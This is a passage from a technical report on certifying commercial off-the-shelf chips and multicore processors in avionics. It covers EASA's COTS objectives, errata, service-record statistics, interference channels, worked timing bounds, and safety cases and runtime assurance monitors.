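Customers do not learn of changes as reliably as the objective suggests. Condra and colleagues report that makers routinely alter the design, materials, production and even performance of a chip that is already on sale. An industry standard, JESD46D, requires makers to notify customers of any major change, meaning one that affects a chip's form, fit or function or makes it less reliable. But the annex that defines which changes are major is only a suggestion. Notices can also fail to reach companies further along the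 supply chain. The company that assembles a memory card may never have required its own suppliers to follow the standard, and the avionics company that buys the card may learn that it contains a new memory chip only when the card fails, in a test or in flight. Condra and colleagues recommend that avionics companies make the standard and its annex a condition of purchase, and that they assign people to read the notices and assess how each change affects their equipment. A small customer may find it hard to impose that purchase condition on a large chip maker.

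COTS-3 concerns chips that the applicant uses beyond the limits on the data sheet, where the maker's guarantee ends. The applicant must then establish for itself that the chip is reliable and suitable. Condra and colleagues give −40 to +125 °C as a typical temperature range for airborne equipment, while most commercial chips have an upper limit of +85 °C. In engine controllers, complex commercial chips typically work above 100 °C, and the designers have no alternative.

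To properly approve a chip for use above its rated temperature, a buyer would need to know about its internal design and manufacture, which is usually the information the buyer lacks. Tests on new chips can show that they work at 110 °C, but heat also speeds up wear, so a chip could pass every test and still fail years early. Condra and colleagues discourage the practice except where there is no reasonable alternative. They add that very few independent laboratories have the equipment to test chips in this way, and fewer still can reproduce the original maker's methods.

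COTS-4 deals with microcode, small built-in programs that carry out some of a chip's functions. EASA treats microcode as part of the chip if the maker qualified the two together and controls the versions. Otherwise, or if the applicant has changed the microcode, the applicant must propose a separate way to show that the microcode is acceptable.

This assumes that the applicant knows the program is there. Condra and colleagues describe storage chips with embedded controllers that spread wear across the memory, correct errors and retire bad blocks. Buyers often do not know about the controller, or discover it late in a product's life. Its code is proprietary, so the applicant cannot apply either the software standard or the hardware standard to it. Sometimes this does not matter, because equipment that stores a checksum with its data can detect corruption without anyone knowing how the controller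 works. For other cases, Condra and colleagues suggest that authorities keep a shared database of classified devices, so that applicants do not each have to repeat the work.

### Known faults and possible failures

The applicant cannot search the design for faults, so under COTS-5 it has to rely on those that the maker and other customers have found. The applicant goes through the errata, picks out those that matter for its use, and finds and verifies a remedy for each. The remedy can be in software. For example, software could get around the Pentium's division fault by recognizing the risky divisors and scaling both numbers before dividing. The people responsible for the software would then have to verify that this worked.

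The value of the objective depends on how good the list is, and Condra and colleagues found no standard for that. They propose that applicants ask whether the list

- identifies the affected part numbers and versions;
- explains each fault, its effect on users and any way around it;
- states whether the maker plans to correct the fault;
- comes out often enough, and how long a newly discovered fault takes to appear in it.

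They would also ask whether the maker warns customers of a serious fault before the next edition. The delay can matter a great deal. Intel's staff knew about the division fault for months before Thomas Nicely found it. Some complex chips have no published errata, so the applicant has to ask how the maker learns of bugs and tells customers about them, and whether it can test every setting itself.

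Errata lists keep growing after a chip goes on sale, typically for years in the case of a processor, because makers cannot fully test such complex products and rely partly on customers' experience to complete the testing. Authorities have therefore taken the trend in new errata as a sign of maturity. According to Condra and colleagues, EASA's *Certification Memorandum* (2011) called for evidence that new errata were becoming rarer. Berthon and colleagues confirm that engineers usually judge maturity by plotting new errata over time, but warn that undiscovered errors may remain.

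A decline in new errata is also ambiguous, because their number depends on how many people use the chip, and in how many different ways, as well as on how many faults are left. It will fall if the chip is nearly free of faults, but also if customers move to a newer model and stop finding faults in the old one. An applicant could strengthen the evidence by showing that use of the chip stayed high and varied while new errata declined.

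Under COTS-6, the applicant also considers failures that nobody has seen yet. It identifies how each function it uses could fail, and any common modes, in which one cause makes several things fail at once. For example, two landing-aid computers with the same processor would share any design fault in it. The applicant then passes the results to the safety assessment of the whole system. The consultation draft limited this work to levels A and B, and the common-mode part to level A, but the final text has no such limits.

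An applicant that cannot see the circuit has to describe failures by their effects at the chip's outputs. A result may be wrong, late or missing, or it may stop changing. This description is often sufficient, as it was for the windshear system, whose possible failures engineers could list without following its software. But it works only if internal failures affect the outputs. EASA's *COTS-AEH*, a research project on chips in level A systems, investigated when they do.

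### The usage domain

Nobody can verify every configuration of a complex chip, so under COTS-7 the applicant defines how it will use the chip and verifies that use. The usage domain is the functions, settings and operating limits that the applicant has declared and checked. EASA expects the configuration to cover the functions in use and their modes, the unused functions and how the applicant switches them off, what happens at power-on and reset, the clocks, and conditions such as temperature and supply voltage. The applicant must also verify the chip's interfaces with its software and with other hardware.

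Fixing the configuration settings greatly reduces the number of cases to verify. A chip with only 100 independent on-off settings has about 10³⁰ possible configurations, and an applicant that fixes every setting has to verify only one. But the input data can still vary as much as before. Almost any usage domain for the Pentium would have included division, and verifying that the division instruction was switched on and correctly connected would not have found the five wrong entries in its lookup table.

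At levels A and B, the applicant must show that unused functions do not compromise the functions it uses, because different parts of a chip often share memory and internal connections. If the landing aid does not need the processor's graphics unit, for example, an accidentally activated unit might overwrite data or take up memory bandwidth that the network needs. EASA recommends deactivating unused functions where the chip has an effective way to do so, and verifying that the deactivation works. Otherwise, the applicant must show in some other way that the function is harmless. The applicant must show separately that the cores it does use will not disturb one another.

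COTS-8 protects the usage domain once the equipment is in service. A chip holds its configuration in small internal stores called registers, which faulty software or a disturbance could alter. The critical settings are those that the applicant considers necessary for proper use and whose accidental alteration could stop the hardware from performing its function. At levels A and B, the applicant must provide and verify a remedy for such alterations. For example, software could regularly compare the registers with a stored copy and restart the chip if they differ. The applicant often can't predict what a wrong setting would do, though the maker's engineers might, so it has to detect the change or limit its effects.

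Before EASA published these objectives, Condra and colleagues had combined earlier European and American guidance into a four-step procedure.

1. Collect the data sheet, manuals, errata and any other information that the applicant can request, buy or produce by testing.
2. Define the usage domain, including the means of controlling unused functions.
3. If the chip is new or highly complex, validate the domain against the safety and system requirements. This includes testing the functions in use, checking the workarounds for errata, and analysing what would happen if an unused function came on.
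4. Where the applicant cannot finish step 2 or 3, rely on a safety net, meaning monitoring and protection outside the chip.

They also pointed out weaknesses in the procedure. Validating the domain of a highly complex chip can be an extremely large task, and the maker's documentation is often incomplete, so the applicant may be unable to finish the validation or even define the domain fully.

### Features that the manual leaves out

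Chips often contain circuits that the maker never meant its customers to use. Condra and colleagues list circuits for testing new chips at the factory, finding bugs and counting internal events, as well as unreleased functions that the maker is trying out in silicon. The maker may share the details with companies that build test equipment, but rarely with ordinary buyers. If such a feature came on during a flight, it could change or disable what the chip was doing.

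An applicant can block some of these features without knowing what they do. If a debugging function can be started only through a test port, the applicant can wire the port's pins so that no command gets through. In other cases, nobody outside the company knows what keeps the feature off. Condra and colleagues consider it impractical for makers to document everything, because most customers have no use for the information, makers regard it as proprietary, and supporting it would cost too much. They recommend that the two industries agree on a minimum set of facts to give aviation customers. An informal group called MultiCore for Avionics was already trying to arrange such exchanges with processor makers.

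COTS-7 covers unused functions, but an applicant cannot show that a function is harmless without knowing that it exists. The applicant can only prepare for the effects of an unknown function, by detecting odd behaviour from outside the processor and limiting the damage.

Undocumented features were one of 22 issues that Condra and colleagues examined, from counterfeit parts to lead-free solder. They concluded that methods for demonstrating the safe use of commercial off-the-shelf (COTS) hardware are "difficult, if not impossible, to define in any objective way", and that the industry had no consensus on them. Since then, the engineering society SAE has published *ARP7495 Methods to Address Specific Issues Related to COTS Electronic Components* (2020), which adds no certification requirements but collects recommended practices for 12 hardware issues and examples of evidence that a company has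 dealt with them.

### Checking the chip through the equipment around it

Engineers who cannot verify the inside of a chip may be able to verify the equipment it sits in and draw conclusions about the chip. Berthon and colleagues think this works for a plain processor core. Software can act on a core only through its instruction set, so an applicant that tests the finished software on the actual chip also tests the core in the way the software will use it. They consider this a perfect example of the behaviour of the whole determining that of the part.

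The Pentium is a counterexample, because programs used its division instruction exactly as the manual described and still got wrong answers for some numbers. Testing a finished program on the chip could exercise every instruction in the program but only a tiny fraction of the values it might divide. The method is still useful because it focuses the tests on the instructions that matter, but it cannot show that the core is free of faults. Berthon and colleagues do not extend the argument to microcontrollers with complex built-in peripherals.

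They are more sceptical about safety nets. They argue that a net can catch only the errors it is sensitive enough to detect, and that engineers who do not know what errors a chip contains cannot tailor the net to them. In the landing aid, a monitor could compare the reported runway position with one calculated from satellite navigation. It would catch an error of 500 metres whatever had gone wrong in the processor, but it might miss an error of five metres. That could be good enough if the safety assessment shows that only large errors are dangerous. The assessor would then need to understand the landing and the monitor, but could know much less about the chip. The monitor should run on a different processor, because one fault could otherwise disable both the landing aid and the monitor.

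Berthon and colleagues propose organizing the evidence around six attributes derived from the regulations. The chip should have a known function, suit its purpose, work safely when installed, have suitable technical characteristics, tolerate its operating conditions, and keep working throughout its life. Engineers would then check that the attributes are consistent with one another, for example that the known function suits the purpose. The checklist is sensible and would help an assessor notice missing evidence. Berthon and colleagues believe that applicants can easily use it for bought-in chips, but they admit that the data sheet, which still has to provide most of the facts, is a limited basis for modelling a chip.

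### How British nuclear regulators assess smart instruments

Nuclear plants have a similar problem with "smart" instruments, such as pressure sensors that contain a microprocessor and a program written by the maker. The buyer can adjust settings but not change the program, and most of the maker's customers are in other industries. In its *Safety Assessment Principles*, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation expects two separate kinds of evidence for computer-based safety systems.

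The first kind of evidence, called production excellence, shows that the maker followed accepted standards, managed quality properly and tested every function. British nuclear companies collect it for smart instruments using a questionnaire called Emphasis, which is based on the industrial safety standard IEC 61508. For the second kind, called independent confidence-building, people who do not work for the maker check the finished product. They may analyse its source code, run large numbers of realistic tests, or study its record in other plants. The more important the instrument is to safety, the more thorough both kinds have to be.

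Where the maker's records are inadequate, the plant's operator does compensating work to address the specific weakness. If the maker has no record of reviewing its code, an independent team might analyse the code. If the maker never tested the instrument with abnormal inputs, the operator might do so. This work makes up for missing evidence of good production, but it does not count as the independent check, which the operator must still provide.

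The eight COTS objectives contain very little about how the maker developed the chip. EASA assumes that the records are usually unavailable and concentrates on what the applicant does with the chip. Its approach is much closer to the British one for design blocks that applicants buy and build into their own custom chips. For these blocks, the applicant must assess whether the provider verified the block through a trustworthy process that covered the intended use. The applicant must also plan its own verification to address any weakness in the provider's, and do further development assurance work if the documentation, error reports or service experience are inadequate.

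The British approach gives an assessor more evidence, because reviewing how a device was produced and checking it independently can each reveal problems that the other misses. But it needs the maker's cooperation. A plant that needs a pressure sensor can turn to another supplier if the first refuses to show its records, while an avionics company that needs a fast multicore processor has few suppliers to choose from. The sensor's microprocessor is usually bought in too, so even a cooperative sensor maker may have no development records for it.

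Nuclear assessors also have an advantage in testing, because many protection systems act only when something goes wrong. Engineers can therefore set a target for failures per demand, such as one in 1,000, and about 3,000 realistic tests without a failure are enough to support it with 95 per cent confidence. An aircraft system that works continuously, with a target of one failure in a billion hours, is much harder to test.

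### What a service record can show

Applicants often point out that a chip has already worked for years in other products. DO-254 allows them to use service experience to support a bought-in chip, and does not exclude experience outside aviation. According to the DO-254 passage quoted by Berthon and colleagues, wide and successful use may give confidence that a design is mature and free of errors. The degree of confidence depends first on the number of hours in service.

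Suppose that a chip fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour and that failures occur independently. The probability of no failures in n hours is then e^(−λn). The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = 2.996 / n, or about 3 / n.

Higher rates would make the record even less likely, so the assessor can reject them at this level of confidence. The table applies the formula to three of the failure rates that aviation authorities permit.

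| Failure rate to support | Failure-free hours needed | Time with one unit | Time with 10,000 units running day and night |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years | 30 hours |
| One in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years | 4 months |
| One in a billion hours | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 34 years |

The last figure is about three times the result from Butler and Finelli's (1993) formula, because their formula gives the average time until a first failure, and reaching 95 per cent confidence takes longer.

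Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. For an assessor with no strong prior opinion, the probability that a system will survive another t hours after n hours without failure is roughly n / (n + t). After a billion failure-free hours, the chance of surviving the next billion is therefore only about even. An assessor could justify more confidence only by having good reason to expect very few failures before seeing the record. For a custom chip, that reason might come from knowing the design and how the engineers checked it, but the buyer of a COTS chip has much less of this information.

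A popular chip can accumulate the hours quickly. Ten million phones used eight hours a day would produce 3 billion hours in 38 days. But the hours count only if they come from the same version of the chip, in the same kind of use, and if somebody would have reported any failures.

The first condition is hard to meet because manufacturers keep changing their products. An applicant may combine the operating hours of two versions only if it can show that the differences do not matter, which it cannot do for changes it does not know about. Correcting a fault also creates a new version, so strictly speaking the count of hours returns to zero, even though the correction has probably improved the chip.

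The requirement of similar use is strict, so the applicant has to compare the usage domain behind the service record with its own. The Pentium's division failed about 45,000 times as often for divisors just below certain whole numbers as it did overall. A clean record from users who rarely divided by such numbers would have been almost useless to someone whose program did so constantly. Configuration and temperature matter too. Phone makers may switch on functions that the landing aid leaves off and never use some that it needs, and a phone spends little time at the temperatures that avionics must withstand.

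Users may also fail to notice or report failures. Even by Intel's low estimate, a million spreadsheet users would have encountered about 37 division errors a year between them, yet it took a mathematician checking his own results to trace one to the chip. Someone whose phone freezes usually restarts it and forgets about it. If the maker hears of only one failure in a hundred, a record with no reported failures supports a bound of 300 / n instead of 3 / n, and the applicant needs a hundred times as many hours to support the same bound.

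Records from an applicant's own equipment are smaller but much better on all three counts, because airlines log faults and the applicant knows which version it installed. Suppose that 200 aircraft already carry the landing aid's processor in similar equipment, with the same settings, and each flies 3,000 hours a year. After one year without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is five per million hours. This is below the limit of one per 100,000 hours for a major failure, but 5,000 times the limit for a catastrophic one.

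## Showing that processor cores do not disturb one another

Even if the landing aid's processor has a clean service record, it could deliver a runway position too late once the applicant installs new software on its other cores. The cores share parts of the chip, so a program on one core may have to wait while a program on another uses a shared part. The length of the wait depends on circuits that the chip maker does not fully describe. Authorities still approve such processors if the applicant can show that the delay stays within a limit. This is the clearest case in aviation of an authority accepting a partly unknown mechanism as long as its effects are bounded.

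EASA's guidance is *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors* (2022), and its American counterpart is the FAA's *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024). The central term in the EASA guidance is "interference channel", a property of the chip or its operating software through which programs may disturb one another.

### How one core delays another

Each core usually has a private cache, a small, fast memory that holds copies of data the core has recently used. If the data it needs is not there, the core looks in a larger cache that all the cores share, and then in main memory, which is much slower. These requests travel over the interconnect, a set of internal links, and the chip decides which core's request goes first.

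One core can push another's data out of the shared cache, or two cores can try to access main memory at once, so that one has to wait. Aventini, Degot and colleagues call this direct interference in *The Multicore Conundrum*, which describes the experience of Airbus Helicopters. They use the term indirect interference for cases where the chip changes its own behaviour under load. For example, an interconnect that normally serves the cores in a fixed order of priority may unexpectedly start to serve them in turn, which makes the engineers' earlier estimates of the delay wrong.

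Even private caches can be interference channels. *Interferences within a certifiable design methodology for high-performance multi-core platforms* (Khelassi, Suchert and colleagues, 2026) analyses the Raspberry Pi 4, a small computer with four cores. Everything in its private data caches must also be in the shared cache, so when one core pushes an item out of the shared cache, another core may lose its private copy.

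An applicant needs to know a task's worst-case execution time, the longest it can take. Chip makers have little reason to work this out. *Assurance of Multicore Processors in Airborne Systems* (Mutuel, Jean and colleagues, 2017) explains that chip makers regard interference as a performance bottleneck, while avionics companies have to treat it as a malfunction. In some systems, a single missed deadline could be catastrophic.

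### Measured slowdowns

Sullivan, Manley and colleagues (2024), in *Per-Bank Bandwidth Regulation of Shared Last-Level Cache for Real-Time Systems*, measured how much cores can slow one another on two inexpensive four-core computers. They ran a test program on one core, first alone and then while programs on the other cores flooded the shared cache with requests. The flooding made the test program take up to 8.7 times as long on the Raspberry Pi 4 and up to 3.5 times as long on the BeagleV Ahead.

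These slowdowns occurred even though the researchers had given the test program its own part of the shared cache, so the other cores could not push its data out. They arose because the cache has several banks, each able to handle only a limited number of requests at a time. When the competing programs used a different bank, the test program did not slow down.

Aventini and colleagues recommend the same kind of division, known as cache colouring, and write that it eliminates timing interference. But the results of Sullivan and colleagues show that colouring removes only one cause of this interference, so an applicant who relied on it alone could miss a severe delay.

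Other figures are harder to compare. Aventini and colleagues report that a single load instruction took ten times as long while another core wrote to the shared cache, but a whole program contains many instructions that do not use that cache. *Measuring the Impact of Interference Channels on Multicore Avionics* (VanderLeest and Thompson, 2020) cites a 300-fold slowdown from a finely tuned attack on a shared structure in a cache. Ordinary flight software would not behave like an attack, so these figures show how much slowdown is possible on a chip, not how much would typically occur on an aircraft.

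The runway network may still place a heavy load on the resources it shares with other cores. Neural networks spend much of their time multiplying matrices, and Khelassi and colleagues found that the elongated matrices common in modern networks cause many more accesses to the shared cache.

### What the authorities ask for

EASA's guidance has ten objectives. It applies when at least two cores are active and the chip or any program on it has assurance level A, B or C. It exempts cores that run identical software in step so that the system can compare their outputs.

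| Group | What the applicant must do | At level C |
|---|---|---|
| Planning (2 objectives) | Identify the chip, active cores and software; describe how programs will share the chip | Both apply |
| Configuration (2) | Record the settings that meet the requirements; protect critical settings from accidental change | Only the first applies |
| Interference and capacity (2) | Find the channels and verify the mitigation; show that demand does not exceed capacity | The first is sometimes optional; the second does not apply |
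| Software verification (2) | Show that all programs work and finish in time; test how they exchange data and affect one another's execution | Both apply |
| Error handling (1) | Detect failures in the chip and contain their effects within the equipment | Does not apply |
| Summary (1) | Document how the applicant met the objectives | Applies |

Planning includes listing features that change the chip's behaviour while it runs. *Towards a multi-core certification Job-Aid for AMC 20-193* (Sharp, Standish and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Intel's Management Engine, which can slow an overheating processor without involving any software. Slowing down protects a desktop computer, but it could make a landing aid miss its deadline. Specialists at two British defence organizations and the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR wrote the paper, which includes questions for assessors to ask under each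 objective.

The applicant then fixes the configuration, including which cores run, at what speed, and how they share the cache. Objective COTS-8 in the hardware guidance covers protecting critical settings. Sharp and colleagues add that microcode changes can alter timing. Some processors became significantly slower when makers changed their microcode to close the Spectre security hole, so an applicant would have to reconsider its timing evidence after such an update.

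Next, the applicant identifies the interference channels and chooses how to deal with each one. It can switch off a shared cache, divide it between cores, or prevent two programs from running at the same time. Aventini and colleagues also describe emptying a cache before another core uses it. Every program then starts with the slowest possible memory accesses, but its timing no longer depends on what the previous program left in the cache. Running only one program at a time would avoid most interference but leave the extra cores unused.

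The timing evidence required depends on how well the applicant has separated the programs. On a platform with what EASA calls robust partitioning, no program can exceed its share of time or resources, whatever the other cores do, so the applicant may test each program separately. On other platforms, the applicant may separately test only programs whose interference it has mitigated or ruled out by design. It must test the rest on the actual chip with all the software running. Sharp and colleagues doubt that current hardware features alone can provide robust time partitioning, and expect most applicants to need measurements, safety margins and extensive tests of the complete software.

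At level C, an applicant may skip the interference analysis if the safety analysis does not require robust partitioning, but must then test everything together. Sharp and colleagues advise against skipping it. Their advice makes sense, because without the interference analysis the applicant would have little basis for choosing the most demanding combinations to test.

### A worked timing example

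Suppose that the landing aid has a task that takes 10 ms when it runs alone and must finish within 20 ms. During that time it makes 100,000 memory accesses. Each one may have to wait for one access from each of the three other cores, at 40 ns apiece, or 120 ns in all. In the worst case, the task takes

10 ms + 100,000 × 120 ns = 22 ms.

It misses its deadline. The applicant could solve this by limiting the other cores to a total of 60,000 accesses in any 20 ms period. If each of those accesses can delay the task only once, by at most 40 ns, the worst case is

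10 ms + 60,000 × 40 ns = 12.4 ms.

With this limit, the task meets its deadline with 7.6 ms to spare. It would still meet the deadline if each competing access delayed it by 166 ns, more than four times the assumed delay, so the applicant does not have to know exactly how the chip orders requests. The applicant still needs good reason to believe that a competing access cannot delay the task more than once, that the limit works, and that nothing else slows the task down.

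One method, MemGuard, enforces such a limit by counting each core's memory accesses with the processor's built-in event counters. In the example, it could allow each of the other three cores 1,000 accesses per millisecond and block further accesses until the next millisecond. VanderLeest and Thompson warn that chip makers rarely test these counters properly. Some counters count the wrong events or do not count at all, so the applicant has to check them first.

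The other programs may become much slower. Sullivan and colleagues cite a study in which a similar limit on cache accesses kept the protected task's slowdown to 1.1 times, but slowed the restricted tasks by up to 300 times. Their own design sets a separate limit for each cache bank. On a simulated processor, the restricted programs ran up to 3.66 times as fast as under a limit for the whole cache. An applicant cannot add this circuit to a finished chip, and to get its full benefit on a new one, engineers would have to know which addresses belong to which bank. Otherwise, they can still protect the task by assuming that all accesses go to the same bank, but performance will be lower.

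### What to explain and what to measure

For each channel, the applicant must explain which resource the programs share, which programs can use it at the same time, whether this could cause delays or corrupt data, and how the mitigation works. If the applicant claims that a channel cannot affect the software in its final configuration, EASA requires no mitigation, but Sharp and colleagues would still ask for a justification.

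The applicant can measure a delay without explaining the circuit that causes it. EASA prefers tests on the actual chip to simulations, because interference occurs through "proprietary internal mechanisms" that a simulation may not reproduce. But if the applicant has not mitigated a program's interference, measurement alone is not enough, and EASA expects the applicant to determine the program's worst-case execution time by analysis and confirm it by test.

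*Assurance of Multicore Processors* (Jean, Mutuel and Soulat, 2020) reduces the applicant's case to three claims: that interference adds no more than a stated amount of time, that there are good reasons to trust this figure, and that the verification method is adequate and feasible. A measurement directly supports the first claim, but the other two require an argument about why the tests included the worst case.

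VanderLeest and Thompson, who work for the testing company Rapita Systems, measure delays with interference generators, small programs that each use one shared resource as heavily as possible. They first run a generator alone, then against others on the remaining cores. If it slows down or its timing becomes less predictable, they have found an interference channel. They then find out which shared resources the real software uses and run it against the generators for those resources. They argue that the software's measured running time is an upper bound, because no real application would cause more interference than the generators.

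That is true only if the generators produce the worst pattern of requests, which a tester could easily miss. On the Raspberry Pi, if the generators had used a different cache bank from the test program, the tester would have seen no slowdown and might have concluded that the cache was not an interference channel. Even among tests that targeted the same bank, Sullivan and colleagues found a worse slowdown than an earlier study of the same computer (8.7 times instead of 8.3), partly by varying which subdivisions of the bank the programs used.

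It is also uncertain how delays from separate channels combine. VanderLeest and Thompson consider two resources that slow a task by 5 and 7 per cent. If the cores reach them through independent connections, allowing for 7 per cent may be enough. If the cores reach both through a shared bus, the total may be 12 per cent, or more if congestion causes requests to time out. Aventini and colleagues add the maximum delays together, which would cover the first two cases but not necessarily the extra delay from time-outs.

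Sometimes a test reveals behaviour that nobody can explain. In one of Rapita's customer projects, starting a cache-interference generator on one core of an eight-core processor froze the operating system until the engineers stopped the generator. Aventini and colleagues classify a channel as unexplained if it triggers an unexpected failure in the processor, and they require an investigation with the chip maker. Measuring the failure more precisely would not be enough, because the applicant needs to know what else might trigger it and may be unable to find out without the maker's help.

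### Has the applicant found every channel?

A missed channel can invalidate a calculation even if every figure in it is correct. In the timing example, suppose the applicant overlooked that other cores can push the task's data out of the shared cache. If the task then had to access main memory 80,000 more times at 100 ns each, it would need another 8 ms. The total would be 20.4 ms, just over the deadline.

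The applicant can start with the maker's block diagrams, but these do not show every interaction, and the documentation may be wrong or incomplete. According to VanderLeest and Thompson, a strict requirement to show that interference is bounded would also mean proving that the applicant had found every resource, including undocumented ones, which they consider computationally infeasible. They propose requiring a bound only for the interference channels that analysis has identified as significant. An applicant can meet that requirement, but the analysis may still have missed significant channels. VanderLeest and Thompson rely on expert judgement, independent review and confirmation by measurement to address this.

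The applicant can make the problem smaller by using less of the chip. If each of four cores can be idle, or can read from or write to any of ten shared resources, there are 21⁴, or 194,481, possible combinations. With only three shared resources, there are 7⁴, or 2,401. Mutuel and colleagues argue that multicore processors are too complex for anyone to claim an exhaustive hardware analysis unless a top-down analysis first limits its scope to what the software will use. This is a good reason to define a narrow usage domain, but parts of the chip that the applicant does not know about may remain active.

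Engineers can test the list with PHYLOG, a French method that Khelassi and colleagues use. They build a model of the chip from its documents and use it to predict which combinations of accesses will interfere and which will not. They then run small test programs for these combinations on the chip. If two accesses interfere when the model predicts that they won't, the model is missing something and the engineers revise it. This is more informative than testing only the suspected channels because it also tests the predictions of no interference. It can still miss a channel that appears only under conditions the engineers did not test.

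When the engineers lack documentation, they make cautious assumptions. Khelassi and colleagues had little information about the Raspberry Pi's graphics unit, so they treated it as a single block whose traffic all passes through one shared port. This avoids assuming that its internal parts can work without disturbing one another, but it does not help with components that the engineers do not know exist.

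Testing the complete software can reveal a channel that is not on the list, but only if the channel causes a noticeable delay during the test. As with service records, a test with no missed deadlines supports only a weak bound. After ten such hours, the 95 per cent upper limit on the rate of missed deadlines is still 0.3 per hour.

Airbus Helicopters may add a general margin to its calculated time "to cover a potential omission". But the applicant has no obvious way to size the margin, since it is meant to cover a delay that nobody has identified. In the timing example, the spare 7.6 ms would have been enough for many missed channels, but not for the one that added 8 ms.

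EASA's objective includes no method for demonstrating completeness, and in the notes EASA tells applicants to treat any channel they discover later in the project like the others. Sharp and colleagues suggest that assessors ask how the applicant gained confidence that the analysis is "sufficiently complete", and whether the applicant's approach was systematic or risk-based. They do not specify what answer would be good enough. The judgement therefore depends heavily on the assessor's expertise and access to the evidence. Sharp and colleagues warn that a chip maker may give the applicant detailed information under a non-disclosure agreement that does not cover the assessor. The applicant would then be relying on facts that the assessor could not check.

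Aventini and colleagues say that replacing the processor means repeating the whole process, which adds cost and delay. They see custom processors with predictable timing as a possible alternative, but do not consider them ready for widespread use.

### Catching the delays that analysis missed

The error-handling objective requires applicants at levels A and B to detect failures in the processor and contain their effects. EASA allows them to use a safety net outside the chip but does not require one. Aventini and colleagues consider estimates from incomplete testing insufficient for systems whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. They say a safety net may be necessary, depending on how severe the effects would be.

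Lateness is relatively easy to detect from outside the processor. A separate timer could disconnect the landing aid if 20 ms passed without a new runway position. This would work for any interference channel, including one that nobody had identified. It would not detect a position that arrived on time but was wrong because interference had corrupted the data, so the applicant would need another check for corrupted data.

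The aircraft must also be able to continue safely after the timer disconnects the landing aid. Sharp and colleagues warn that a badly used safety net can weaken the case for a system. For example, a timer that disconnected the aid after one harmless delay could leave the pilots without guidance shortly before touchdown. The applicant must therefore work out how many late positions the aircraft can tolerate, which depends on its speed, its height and how it responds to the controls.

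## Explaining and limiting cyber-physical systems

In a cyber-physical system, software senses and controls physical processes. Such a system can still surprise its engineers when they have a complete description of every part. In an aircraft under automatic control, for example, a timer that disconnects a landing aid when it responds late is easy to understand, but the aircraft's behavior afterward is much harder to predict because it depends on the autopilot, the wind and the pilots.

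### Why complete documents are not enough

One reason is feedback. The position that the landing aid reports changes how the autopilot steers, which changes what the camera sees next. Suppose that once a second the autopilot shifts the aircraft sideways by 1.2 times its measured distance from the runway's centreline. If xₜ is the true distance after t seconds and the measurement is up to date, then

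xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − 1.2xₜ = −0.2xₜ.

An aircraft 10 metres to the right moves to 2 metres on the left, then to 0.4 metres on the right, and soon settles. If the measurement is one second old, then

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − 1.2xₜ₋₁.

When measurements are delayed, an aircraft that has been flying 10 metres to the right moves to 2, 14 and 11.6 metres on the left, then to 5.2 and 19.1 metres on the right, and the swings keep growing. A real aircraft responds more gradually, but delay can destabilize it in the same way. The detector and the autopilot may both be working as documented, since the detector's manual may allow a delay of one second and the autopilot's may guarantee stable flight only with prompt measurements. Engineers will find the problem only if they analyse the two parts together with the motion of the aircraft.

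The physical surroundings also affect what the system does, and nobody can document every gust of wind or wet runway. Subsystems affect one another too, often through something they share. If several use the same faulty sensor, the crew may face multiple warnings at once while an automatic control reacts to the false reading.

*Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)*, a Schloss Dagstuhl seminar report (Greenyer, Lochau and Vogel, 2019), gives two reasons why even a complete description of such a system can go out of date. Parts may join and leave while the system is running, as cars do in traffic, and some systems keep learning.

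### Hazard analysis

The assessor receives an account of how the system could cause harm, rather than a full account of its behaviour. The applicant starts with the functional hazard assessment, which classifies failures by severity and is also used to determine assurance levels. A preliminary safety assessment then examines whether the proposed design can meet the target for each class, and a final assessment examines whether the finished design meets it. The early steps are useful only if engineers can still change the design.

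Engineers often work out the probability of a dangerous event from the combinations of failures that would cause it. Suppose that the landing aid reports a dangerously wrong position once in 10,000 hours, and that a separate monitor misses one in 1,000 of these errors. The rate of undetected errors is

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷ per hour,

which is the limit for a hazardous failure. But if a tenth of the errors occur in conditions that also defeat the monitor, the rate is at least 10⁻⁵, a hundred times the limit. The assessor therefore has to ask why the two should fail independently, and for this it helps to know something about how each one works.

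### Safety cases, operating domains and recorders

A hazard analysis produces many separate documents. A safety case connects them in a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the landing aid, the main claim might be that it is safe for daylight approaches to certain runways. Supporting claims might be that the monitor catches large errors, that the crew can always break off the landing, and that the aid produces results on time. Each claim needs evidence, such as test results or a timing analysis. British regulators and armed forces have used safety cases for decades, while civil aviation relies more on showing compliance with individual requirements.

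A safety case gives an assessor an explicit argument to challenge. But the applicant writes it, and people who set out to show that something is safe may overlook evidence that it is not. In 2006 a fuel fire destroyed a British Nimrod patrol aircraft over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, which an official review in 2009 condemned as careless work by people who already assumed the Nimrod was safe.

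A working group at the Dagstuhl seminar pointed out that certification agencies must also be able to understand the assurance cases they receive, which cover security as well as safety. The group noted that the goals of safety engineers and security engineers can conflict, because security engineers want frequent software updates and each update may require certifying the system again.

Every safety case depends on an operational design domain, the conditions under which the system is meant to work and for which the applicant has shown its performance. It plays much the same role as a chip's usage domain but is harder to enforce. Software can compare a processor's settings with a stored copy, but a person or an instrument has to detect when fog, for example, becomes too thick. The applicant therefore has to explain how the crew or the equipment will detect that the aircraft is leaving the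 domain, and what will happen then.

US rules require modern airliners to carry flight recorders that capture at least 88 kinds of data, including control movements and airspeed. Investigators use this data to reconstruct accidents. A recording can show that an assumption in the safety case was false, but only after the authority has approved the aircraft.

### A simple monitor with a trusted backup

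Runtime assurance limits a system's behaviour during operation. ASTM International's standard F3269, published for drones in 2017 and extended to other aircraft in 2021, describes this approach. A complex function controls the aircraft under normal conditions, but nobody can fully verify it. A simpler monitor therefore checks whether the aircraft is staying within safe limits. If the aircraft is about to leave them, a switch transfers control to a backup that engineers can verify thoroughly. An applicant for certification concentrates its evidence on the monitor, the switch and the backup.

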